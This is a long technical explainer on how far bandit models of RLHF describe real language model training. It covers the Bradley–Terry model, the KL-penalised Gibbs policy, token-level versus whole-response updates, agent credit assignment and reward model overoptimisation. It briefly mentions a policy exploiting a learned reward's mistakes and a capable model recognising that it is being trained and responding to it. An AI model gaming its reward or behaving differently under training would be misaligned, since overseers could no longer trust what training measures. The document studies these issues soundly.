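# How far bandit models of RLHF transfer to real language model training

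## What is a bandit model of RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model then trains to write responses that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF to make chatbots follow instructions and avoid harmful output. It is also the subject of much research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

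A bandit model of RLHF is a simplified mathematical description of the training, based on the problem of a gambler who must find out by trial which slot machine lever pays best. The prompt is the situation, each complete response is a lever, and a human comparison is noisy evidence about which of two levers pays more. This description leaves out most of what makes language models distinctive, such as the fact that they write one piece of a word at a time and that a single network produces every response. These simplifications make the problem small enough to prove theorems about, but whether the theorems describe real training is an empirical question.

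### The training pipeline

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version of RLHF that became the reference point for later work. They started from GPT-3, a base model, meaning a network that had learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text. They fine-tuned it on human-written demonstrations of good responses to about 13,000 prompts. For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons.

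They used these pairs to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. In the last step, they ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts without human labels. The language model wrote a response, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Training also penalised the language model at each token for departing from the fine-tuned model it started from.

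That penalty goes back to earlier work on GPT-2. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to choose the best of four continuations of a text. They added a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original model's. They wrote that the penalty keeps the output varied and keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. In their style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the labellers judged only style.

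Training recipes have since grown longer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which follows the field into 2026, describes pipelines with many rounds, specialist models that developers merge at the end, and large stages of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer and no reward model is needed. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, ends with a stage that mixes rewards from checked answers with learned preference rewards. These recipes still contain the core that bandit models describe, in which the model receives a prompt, writes a whole response and gets a score for it.

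### Slot machines, contexts and duels

A "one-armed bandit" is a slot machine, and in the classic multi-armed bandit problem a gambler chooses which machine's arm to pull in each round (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*). Each arm has an average payoff that the gambler does not know. Pulling an arm reveals one payoff and nothing about what the other arms would have paid, so the gambler has to divide pulls between arms that already look good and arms that might turn out better. Theorists usually score a strategy by its regret, which is how much less it earns in total than a gambler who knew the best arm from the start.

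A contextual bandit adds a situation that the learner sees before choosing. For example, an advertising system receives information about a visitor, picks an advertisement, and records whether the visitor clicks. The choice does not affect which visitors arrive later. In a dueling bandit, or bandit with preference feedback, the learner picks two arms and observes only which one was preferred.

RLHF maps directly onto these pieces. The prompt is the context, and each complete response is an arm. The language model is the policy, which gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt, and the fine-tuned starting model is the reference policy. A labeller's choice between two responses is a duel. Ouyang and colleagues called their setup a "bandit environment" because it presents a prompt, receives a response, gives a reward and ends the episode.

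*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) contrasts the bandit view with a finer-grained one, in which the state is the prompt plus all tokens so far and each action is the next token. The reward then arrives only at the end of the response. According to the survey, the main attraction of the bandit view is that the learner has no environment to explore, since appending a token always has the same known result.

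Treating each possible response as an arm creates a very large number of arms. Ziegler and colleagues let their model write summaries of up to 75 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows more than 10^350 different responses to each prompt. No learner can try them all, so the theory needs a rule for using evidence about one response to estimate the reward of another. The usual rule is to assume a linear reward. A fixed function turns the prompt and response into a list of d numbers, and the true reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The fixed function represents a pretrained language model with its last layer removed.

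### From comparisons to rewards

To connect duels with payoffs, nearly all of this theory uses the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x. The chance that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂ is then

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The chance rises to 88 per cent for a gap of 2 and 95 per cent for a gap of 3. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-reward response is chosen. The usual way to train a reward model is to find the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

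The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on differences between rewards, so comparisons can't determine the overall level of reward for a prompt. Adding 10 to the reward of every response would not change any labeller's behaviour. The scale of the rewards does have meaning, because it encodes how consistent people are. Papers in this field often assume for convenience that rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under Bradley–Terry, this implies that the best possible response beats the worst only 73 per cent of the time, which is implausibly low. A wider range fixes this, but Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* that a constant in the theoretical guarantees can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards, because near-certain comparisons carry little information about exactly how large a gap is.

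Real labellers are noisy. Those who produced the training data for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that their disagreement has the logistic form and reflects a single reward, but the agreement rate doesn't establish either.

### The penalised objective and its exact solution

Reinforcement learning in RLHF tries to maximise

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

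where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the reference policy, and E averages over prompts and over responses that π produces. For one prompt, the KL divergence is the average under π of log(π(y)/π₀(y)), in units of nats. The number β sets the price of moving away. Notation in the literature is a trap here: some papers write η for this same weight, and others write η for 1/β, so that a large η means a strong penalty in the former and a weak one in the latter. With η = 1/β, which is now the commoner choice, large means weak.

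The objective has an exact solution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced the training method of the same name (DPO), derives it in a few lines. Fix a prompt and drop it from the notation. Then

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))].

Move the reward inside the logarithm, using r(y) = β log exp(r(y)/β):

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / (π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum Z, and let G(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Substituting gives

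J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ G).

The term β log Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the unique best policy is the Gibbs policy G, which multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. By the last line, any other policy's objective value is lower than G's by exactly β times its KL divergence from G.

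Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. Response A is bland and common, B is better but less common, and C is best but rare.

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Reference probability | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 1 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| Gibbs policy, β = 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 1.78 | 2.79 |

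For β = 1, the multipliers are exp(0) = 1, exp(1) = 2.72 and exp(2) = 7.39. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.76 and 0.15, which sum to 1.61. Dividing each by 1.61 gives the third row of the table. At β = 0.25, the multipliers are 1, 55 and 2,981, and C gets most of the probability.

With the strong penalty, the best response, C, remains the least likely of the three. C overtakes B only when exp(1/β) exceeds 14, the ratio of B's reference probability to C's, so β must be below about 0.38. C's probability under the optimal policy also depends heavily on its reference probability. If that were one in a million, with the rest of C's original share given to B, the optimal policy would choose C less than 0.02 per cent of the time even at β = 0.25. A response with reference probability zero stays at zero for any β, so the optimal policy only reweights responses the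 reference model could already produce.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the same formula as Bayesian inference. The reference policy serves as a prior belief about good text, the exponentiated reward serves as evidence, and the Gibbs policy is the resulting posterior. In this interpretation, the penalty helps define the goal. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which is rarely desirable in a system that writes text.

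Ziegler and colleagues ran an early, small-scale test of whether real training reaches this solution. They trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, rewarding it for 24-token continuations that a classifier rated as positive in sentiment. They estimated the best attainable reward at each KL by drawing many samples from the original model and reweighting them. After two million training episodes, the trained model's reward was still significantly below this estimate, but longer training largely closed the gap. The result supports the Gibbs policy as a description of where training is heading, though only at modest distances from the reference, because the samples needed for the estimate became too rare to draw at larger distances. The test also used a known reward and no human comparisons.

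### Coverage

C's rarity is an example of poor coverage. Coverage is how much probability the data, or the base model, gives to the responses that matter, especially the best ones. One simple measure is a response's probability under the target policy divided by its probability under the reference. For C at β = 0.25, this ratio is 0.79/0.02, or about 39.

That ratio treats each response separately, ignoring what the reward of one response implies about the reward of another. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition that allows for generalisation. It compares the squared disagreement between two candidate reward functions on one prompt and response with their average squared disagreement on data from the reference policy. The coverage coefficient, D², is the largest such ratio over all pairs of candidates and all responses.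 If D² is small, two reward functions that agree on the reference policy's data cannot differ much anywhere, so a learner can safely judge rare responses by common ones. With a large D², the reward of an unusual response may remain uncertain even when the learner seems to predict rewards well on that data.

### From machine translation to a theory of RLHF

The bandit view of text generation is older than RLHF for chatbots. Sokolov and colleagues wanted a translation system that could learn from users who might score a translation but would never write a correct one. Their algorithm proposed one translation, received a single score for it, and moved the system's weights away from that translation's features in proportion to how bad the score was. They simulated the users with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a reference translation. In a test that adapted a system from European Parliament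 proceedings to news commentary, BLEU rose from 0.258 to 0.271. A dueling version reached 0.273, and a system trained on full in-domain translations reached 0.285. Learning from single scores therefore achieved slightly under half of the improvement from full translations. A year later, *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) applied the method to neural networks.

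*One Framework to Rule Them All* (Cai, 2025) argues that the algorithms used in those translation systems and in RLHF do not differ markedly. In both, the system samples a complete output, receives one reward for the whole output, and raises or lowers the probability of every token in it accordingly. Cai treats GRPO, a method now common in RLVR that scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, as the same estimator with a particular choice of baseline and scaling. Cai also rewrites DPO in this form, with rewards of +1 and −1 and an extra weight on pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The argument is algebraic, so it shows that the update rules are similar in form but not how any of them behaves in a large network.

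Theory aimed at RLHF itself arrived in 2023, when Zhu, Jordan and Jiao's *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* modelled the InstructGPT recipe as a contextual bandit with a linear reward and a fixed set of comparisons. They showed that the standard reward-model fit converges on the true reward, with an error that shrinks as the square root of d/n for d reward features and n comparisons. They also constructed cases where the policy that picks the top-scoring response stays at least 0.1 short of the best attainable reward, however large n becomes. This happens because the fit is accurate on average over the data, but the top-scoring response may rarely appear in the data. A pessimistic learner, which lowers the scores of responses with little data behind them, avoids this failure given suitable data coverage.

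Their learner had no KL penalty and ended up with a single response for each prompt. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, objected that RLHF does not train this kind of policy. They added the penalty to the objective, which makes the optimum a Gibbs policy, and analysed learning from a fixed dataset, from fresh comparisons, and from a mixture of the two. Much of the later theory uses their formulation. Zhao and colleagues then showed that the penalty reduces the data needed to reach a small enough error. Halving the remaining error takes about four times the data without the penalty, but only twice the data with it once the target error is small enough. Their lower bound shows that this saving begins at an error of roughly β, the strength of the penalty, so a weaker penalty helps only at smaller errors.

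By 2026 this had become a specialism of its own, with results for bandits, multi-step problems and two-player games. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026) prove in *When Greedy Sampling Explores* that a learner can do without deliberate exploration. It fits a reward to the data so far, samples from the corresponding Gibbs policy, and repeats, and its regret grows only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. For rewards between 0 and 1, their bound contains the factor exp(2/β), which is about 485 million at β = 0.1. They note that explicit exploration gives the better guarantee when the penalty is weak. Ziegler and colleagues ran their summarisation experiments with β at 0.1 and 0.03, on rewards with a wider spread, and the bound should not be read as a forecast of how many labels a run like that needs.

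### Three things a theorem can be about

Results in this literature answer different questions, and evidence against one kind may leave the others untouched.

Statistical analyses, such as those by Zhu, Xiong, Zhao, Wang and their respective colleagues, work out how much data a learner needs. These analyses focus on uncertainty about the reward and mostly assume that the optimisation problem is solved. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, give their learner an oracle that returns the exact Gibbs policy for any reward function. An experiment in which PPO becomes unstable is therefore of little relevance to their theorems, but one in which more comparisons fail to improve the reward model is directly relevant.

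The Gibbs formula describes the optimal policy. It requires no data and holds for any reward used in training, including one from a faulty reward model, but it assumes the policy can give each response any probability. It predicts properties of the optimum, such as how much reward is achievable at a given KL and which responses remain likely as β falls.

A third subject is how the policy changes during gradient training. A correct optimum can matter little in practice if training takes too long to get near it, and Ziegler and colleagues measured this kind of gap between the trained policy and the optimum after two million episodes. The standard simplification for studying training is the tabular softmax policy, which has one free parameter for each response, so changing one response's parameter affects the others only because probabilities must sum to one.

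All three lean on some selection from a short list of assumptions.

| Assumption | In the bandit model | In language model training |
|---|---|---|
| One step | A prompt, one response, one reward, and the episode ends | The model writes token by token, often over many turns or with tools |
| One fixed, expressible reward | A single true reward exists, and the learner's set of candidates contains it | Labellers disagree, and the reward model is an approximation |
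| Independent responses | Each response's probability can move on its own | One network produces them all, so a change to one affects others |
| Passive learner | Updates act on the policy, which has no model of its own training | A capable model may recognise training and respond to it |

The assumption in the second row is the most common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* finds that almost all theoretical work assumes that the reward is bounded and that the model class contains the truth. The third assumption applies most strongly to results on gradient training, because the statistical theory lets evidence about one response's reward inform estimates for others through shared features. The last assumption is usually unstated. The policy in a bandit problem is a table of probabilities, so its responses don't depend on whether someone is grading them.

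Some of the cleanest experiments on these questions use RLVR, where the reward is known and researchers can measure exactly how training used it. RLVR has the same one-step structure as RLHF, and the Gibbs formula applies whenever the run includes a KL penalty. Findings about sampling, rare responses and gradient updates can carry over to human preferences with modest extra assumptions. But RLVR has no labellers or learned reward, so experiments with it cannot test the Bradley–Terry formula or show what happens when a policy exploits a reward model's mistakes.

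### What counts as transfer

A theoretical prediction can be right about language models to different degrees, and the three-response example illustrates each. The weakest success is predicting the correct direction of a change, such as that lowering β raises both reward and KL. Almost any sensible account of training would predict this, so getting it right is only weak evidence for a model. A stronger success is predicting the correct ranking of several methods, datasets or settings, for example that a run starting from a reference policy with more probability on C will end with more of C. A correct ranking is often all a practitioner needs to choose between two options.

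A bandit model gets a threshold right if it correctly predicts where behaviour changes, for example that C becomes the most likely response at a β of about 0.38. Such predictions are risky because they depend on the scale of the reward and the odds between particular responses, and researchers have only partial access to either in a real run. The strictest standard is getting a number right. If the model predicts that 79 per cent of responses will be C at β = 0.25, the share of C in a sample of responses should be near 79 per cent.

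## Can a whole response be treated as a single action?

Treating a whole response as a single action is exact when each training episode consists of one prompt, one response and one final score. The token-by-token and whole-response problems then have the same objective and the same best policy. This equivalence can fail when a user or an environment reacts partway through and the model has to continue from there.

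### Why the reduction is exact

Since appending a token always has the same known result, all the randomness in a response comes from the policy. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, conclude that the token-level problem, in which each token is an action, reduces to a bandit problem. The probability of a response y with tokens y₁, …, y_T is the product of its token probabilities, so

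log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Lambert notes that RLHF implementations usually don't discount later rewards, so the total reward across all tokens is the final score r(x, y). With a discount, a longer response would receive less reward for the same score. The KL penalty also splits into one term per token, because log(π(y)/π₀(y)) is the sum of the log ratios for each token. Every policy therefore has the same value J(π) whether each token or the whole response is treated as an action.

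The Gibbs policy can also generate its responses token by token. Each possible next token's probability is its reference probability multiplied by the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference model's completions from there, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the earlier three-response example, suppose B and C begin with the same token and A begins with a different one. Under the reference policy, the shared token has a probability of 0.30 and leads to B 93 per cent of the time and C 7 per cent. At β = 1, the average after the shared token is 3.03, and after A's token it is 1. The shared token's probability therefore rises to 0.56, and the probability of C after that token rises to 16 per cent. This gives C an overall probability of 0.09, the same as when the formula treats each response as a single arm.

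To see how one reward reaches every token, consider REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. Let R(x, y) be the reward minus the response's KL penalty. REINFORCE samples a response and moves the model's parameters in the direction

(R(x, y) − b) · Σₜ ∇ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁),

where b is a baseline such as the average reward so far. Every token gets the same multiplier, so a clumsy sentence in a good response becomes more likely along with the rest. Over many samples this error averages out, because clumsy sentences also turn up in worse responses. Cai shows that subtracting b leaves the average update unchanged as long as b does not depend on the token chosen. A good baseline only makes the update less noisy.

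### Do token-level methods do better in practice?

Two methods can share an objective and still learn at different speeds. PPO treats each token as an action. It trains a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward from a partial response, and uses the predictions to judge individual tokens. Ahmadian and colleagues tested whether this helps by comparing PPO with REINFORCE and with RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that samples several responses to each prompt and uses the average reward of the other responses as the baseline for each one. They also tested a "vanilla" policy gradient, which works token by token with a learned baseline but omits PPO's other additions.

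The models had about 7 billion parameters, and the rewards came from reward models trained on preference data. GPT-4 then compared the results with reference responses, choosing the trained model's response this often:

| Method | Action | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | Whole response | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE | Whole response | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
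| Vanilla policy gradient | Token | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | Token | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The fairest test of the bandit view compares REINFORCE, which treats the whole response as a single action, with the vanilla policy gradient. REINFORCE performed as well or slightly better. The large gap between RLOO and PPO is harder to interpret, partly because RLOO used more samples per prompt. The PPO run with Llama on dialogue may also have gone badly, since its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, against 60.6 for RLOO.

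In a further experiment, the reward PPO achieved fell steadily as they made it rely more on the value model's predictions and less on the actual final reward. Their explanation is that a pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes the updates much less noisy than when a model learns from scratch, so the value model's errors hurt training more than its predictions help. Since the rewards came from human comparisons, these results are directly relevant to RLHF, though the experiments used only small models, short responses and an AI judge.

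### When the policy moves away from its samples

Token-level and whole-response updates match exactly when the policy being updated is the one that produced the samples. Large training runs often sample a big batch of responses and split it into several updates, so the later updates use responses from an outdated policy. The standard correction weights each response by the ratio of its current probability to its old one, π(y)/π_old(y). For a long response, this ratio is a product of thousands of token ratios and can fluctuate wildly. PPO and GRPO instead use a separate ratio for each token.

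In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that this is a mistake, and that "the unit of optimization objective should match the unit of reward". Their method, GSPO, computes one length-normalised ratio for the whole response and ignores responses whose ratio is too far from 1. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, GSPO scored higher than GRPO in mathematics and programming with the same computing power. It also trained stably without a workaround that GRPO needed.

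GSPO's success is weaker evidence for the bandit view than it looks. GSPO normalises by length, so its update at the sampling policy is REINFORCE's update divided by the response's length, which is not the gradient of the bandit objective. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also tested removing GSPO's ratio weights while still ignoring responses whose ratios were too far from 1. The learning curves mostly overlapped with GSPO's, so the gains may come from ignoring those responses.

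Five months after GSPO, researchers from the same team at Alibaba worked out when token-level updates are justified. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, write each token's ratio as 1 + δₜ. The ratio for the whole response is then

Π(1 + δₜ) ≈ 1 + Σδₜ,

as long as the changes are small. A token-level method follows the gradient of the right-hand side. If each token in a 100-token response has become 0.1 per cent more likely, the true ratio is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1. For 10,000 tokens, the true ratio is about 22,000 and the approximation gives 11. Real changes partly cancel, since some tokens become less likely, but the approximation clearly has less room for error on long responses.

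Their experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model fit this account. Training collapsed quickly when they stopped correcting for small numerical differences between the software that samples responses and the software that updates the model. When they used each batch for several updates, training stayed stable only if they limited how far token probabilities could move and kept the choice of active experts fixed. Dividing each update by response length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered benchmark scores.

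Both sets of experiments used RLVR. The algebra is the same for a learned reward, and the approximation should hold better in ordinary RLHF, where responses are usually shorter. The benchmark gains don't measure how well either method satisfies human preferences.

### Scoring answers and scoring steps

A single final score doesn't show which step of a solution went wrong, so some developers have paid people to grade each step. Researchers call this process supervision, and they call scoring only the final result outcome supervision. If step grades were far more informative than final scores, the bandit view would describe a wasteful way to train.

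Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show that for a fixed dataset the difference is limited. They fit step rewards so that their totals match the recorded final scores. With high probability, the error in the estimated value of a policy is then at most of order

H^(3/2) · √(C · log|𝓡| / n),

where H is the number of steps, n is the number of recorded attempts and |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage: it is the largest ratio between how often the policy takes a given action in a given state and how often the data do. Methods that see step rewards also need data in proportion to C, so outcome supervision costs at most an extra factor that is polynomial in H. A similar bound holds for Bradley–Terry comparisons, again with a factor exponential in the range of rewards.

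Errors on different steps could cancel in the total, but the proof uses states that many attempts pass through to limit this. Different beginnings lead into the same state and different endings follow it, so errors before and after it cannot cancel in every combination. The argument requires that the final score is a sum of step rewards, that the candidate reward functions include the true one, and that the current state contains everything relevant to what follows.

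Text satisfies the last condition in a way that makes the theorem less useful. The state is the whole text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that coverage of steps then amounts to coverage of whole responses. A policy that makes each of 500 tokens 1 per cent more likely makes the full response 145 times more likely. The theorem still implies that step grades have no large advantage, but it no longer guarantees that either kind of feedback needs only a moderate amount of data.

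The gap between learning from final scores and learning from step scores can be much larger when the learner gathers its own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem with d reward features in which learning from final scores takes a number of samples exponential in d, while learning from step scores takes a number proportional to d². The paper also gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from final scores when some data distribution covers every policy under consideration reasonably well and the learner's function classes are rich enough, so the two-step problem must break one of these conditions. A pretrained model that already produces good responses fairly often is probably far from this worst case.

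Badly chosen step rewards can also do harm. One common method estimates a step's value by finishing the attempt many times from that point. Jia and colleagues prove that rewarding each step for how much it improves the expected final score preserves the best policy. Rewarding each step for the expected score itself can change which policy is best.

### Conversations and agents

An agent that searches the web or edits code takes an action, sees the result and then chooses again. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes each new observation o as a random draw from P(o | h, a), where h is the history so far and a is the latest action. The log-probability of a full transcript is now

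Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + Σₜ log P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

REINFORCE still works here because only the first sum depends on the model's parameters, so the second drops out of the gradient. The update multiplies the final reward by the gradient for the tokens that the model wrote.

The Gibbs formula transfers less easily to whole transcripts, because it can change the probability of outcomes the agent doesn't control. Suppose an agent can fix a bug with a reliable method that earns a reward of 1, or try a shortcut that earns 3 one time in five and otherwise nothing, for an average of 0.6. If the reference policy picks each half the time and β = 1, applying the formula to whole transcripts puts 64 per cent of the probability on the shortcut. It also has the shortcut succeed 83 per cent of the time, but the agent can't raise the success rate above one in five. The best policy the agent can follow applies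 the formula to each option's average reward, and picks the reliable method 60 per cent of the time.

Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, states the general rule that in a deterministic environment, the best policy produces exactly the Gibbs distribution over transcripts. In a random environment, the Gibbs formula changes the environment's behaviour as well as the agent's, and favours risky actions. The formula therefore remains exact for an agent that uses only a calculator, or another program that always gives the same output for the same input, however many turns the agent takes.

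Some of the bandit theory's statistical results extend to random environments. For small problems with known rewards, Liu proves that the KL penalty still reduces the data needed once the target error falls below about β, the same threshold that Zhao and colleagues found for bandits. The data needed grows as the cube of the effective number of steps, so doubling the length of the task can require eight times as much.

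Conversations with users may or may not fit the bandit model, depending on how the developer sets up training. The fit is exact if the developer puts the earlier turns of a recorded conversation in the prompt and trains only the next reply. The objective then leaves out how the reply affects the rest of the conversation, except where raters anticipate it. A clarifying question, for instance, might get a low score even if it would lead to a better answer two turns later.

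### One score for a hundred turns

The whole-transcript update can be too noisy to be useful even where it is correct on average. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys work on credit assignment, the problem of finding which actions caused an outcome. A single response to a math problem can run from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. Agents often take 10 to 100 turns, and in one software engineering setup they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call on turn 3 ruins the task, dozens of sensible later actions receive the same penalty as the mistake.

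*RTPO* (2026) argues that the score of a whole trajectory is not a valid signal for any one turn, because it mixes that turn's effect with luck and the choices made in other turns. In plain REINFORCE, this mixing adds noise, but the other influences average out over enough samples. The noise still matters in practice because GRPO compares only a small group of attempts, which may have reached quite different situations by the tenth turn. *TRACE* (2026) notes that such comparisons can rank a successful attempt above a failed one but cannot separate the useful tool calls within an attempt from the harmful ones.

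Some common adaptations also change the average update. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that counts each attempt's reward once per turn when it computes the baseline. If one attempt succeeds in two turns and another fails in eight, the average reward is 0.5 per attempt but 0.2 per turn. Because the number of turns depends on the model's own actions, this baseline breaks the condition under which subtracting a baseline leaves the average update unchanged.

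One remedy is to compare different actions from the same point. *TreeHCA* (2026) branches several continuations from a shared history and uses their final results to estimate how much each turn contributed. This is straightforward within a single response, where the text so far can be fed back into the model, but branching an agent's run also requires restoring files, web pages and other hidden conditions. Zhang proves that without restoring them, or making strong assumptions instead, it may be impossible to tell from a log of text, actions and rewards even whether an action helped or hurt. The survey found 56 methods for assigning credit in language model training, 31 of them wholly or partly for agents. It does not rank them, because their results come from tasks and budgets too varied to compare.

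Developers nevertheless train agents with whole-sequence, bandit-style updates, well outside the setting where the bandit model is exact. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training frontier models, describes applying GSPO to transcripts that contain reasoning, tool calls and tool results, some sampled from a policy up to five versions old.

Treating a whole response as a single action is exact for preference training on single replies and for RLVR on mathematics problems that the model answers in one go, apart from the approximations that come with outdated samples. It is not exact for training agents in unpredictable environments. Lambert describes coding agents as a major influence on recent training recipes, alongside rapid growth in the computing power spent on reinforcement learning. Developers of the leading models have not published full details of their training, so the share of training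 that each kind makes up is unknown.

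## How much real improvement does optimising a learned reward buy?

RLHF optimises a learned reward, called the proxy reward, which is meant to track the quality we actually want, called the gold reward. Optimising the proxy usually raises the gold reward at first, with diminishing returns. Later the gold reward may level off or fall. Optimisation that lowers the gold reward is called overoptimisation. Bandit theory explains the diminishing returns well, but it predicts a fall only with extra assumptions about where the reward model goes wrong.

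### Gold reward can rise and then fall

Measuring overoptimisation with human labellers would take a very large number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. They used this "gold" reward model to score 100,000 pairs of responses, and always labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on these labels, then optimised against each proxy while tracking both the proxy and gold scores.

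They optimised with PPO and also with best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. Best-of-n changes which responses come out without changing the model's parameters. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

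Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the weight on the KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL is four times as large. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation against them could go further before the gold reward fell.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a KL of about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. But they had found both formulas by trying out different curves, so the formulas describe the decline but don't explain why it happens.

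The amount of preference data had a less regular effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold reward, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how much. They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold reward, and the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both.

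Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty increased the proxy reward at a given KL but did not improve the gold reward. The increase in proxy reward was expected, because the Gibbs policy earns the most proxy reward possible for its KL. Runs with different penalties followed the same curve of gold reward against KL, and those with stronger penalties stopped earlier along it. The penalty therefore worked like ending training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

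PPO also used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward. An exact Gibbs policy would need no more KL than best-of-n for the same proxy reward, so real training with PPO clearly falls short of the theoretical optimum here. Some of PPO's changes to the model presumably add KL without affecting the reward. A KL of 10 nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods.

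### The square-root ceiling

Best-of-n is convenient for testing theory because its KL has a simple formula. Rank the starting model's responses by proxy reward, and let u be the share of responses that score below a given one. For a random response, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n responses, u has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, because the other n − 1 responses must all score lower. The KL divergence is then

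∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n−1)/n.

This is exact when no two responses tie and each has negligible probability. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. For instance, if a model has only two equally likely responses, selection can never raise the KL above log 2, or 0.69 nats.

An upper limit on the reward follows from the earlier derivation of the Gibbs policy, which showed that no policy's objective can exceed β log Z. Written out, with E₀ for an average over the starting model's responses, this means that for any policy π

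E_π[r] ≤ β·KL + β log E₀[exp(r/β)].

Suppose that rewards under the starting model follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. Measured from the mean, the average of exp(r/β) is exp(σ²/(2β²)). A policy with a KL of at most K therefore satisfies

gain ≤ βK + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every positive β, and the right-hand side is smallest at β = σ/√(2K). Substituting that value gives

gain ≤ σ√(2K).

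The Gibbs policy reaches this upper bound. Multiplying a Gaussian by exp(r/β) raises its mean by σ²/β and gives a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) from the original, and these two values satisfy the formula with equality.

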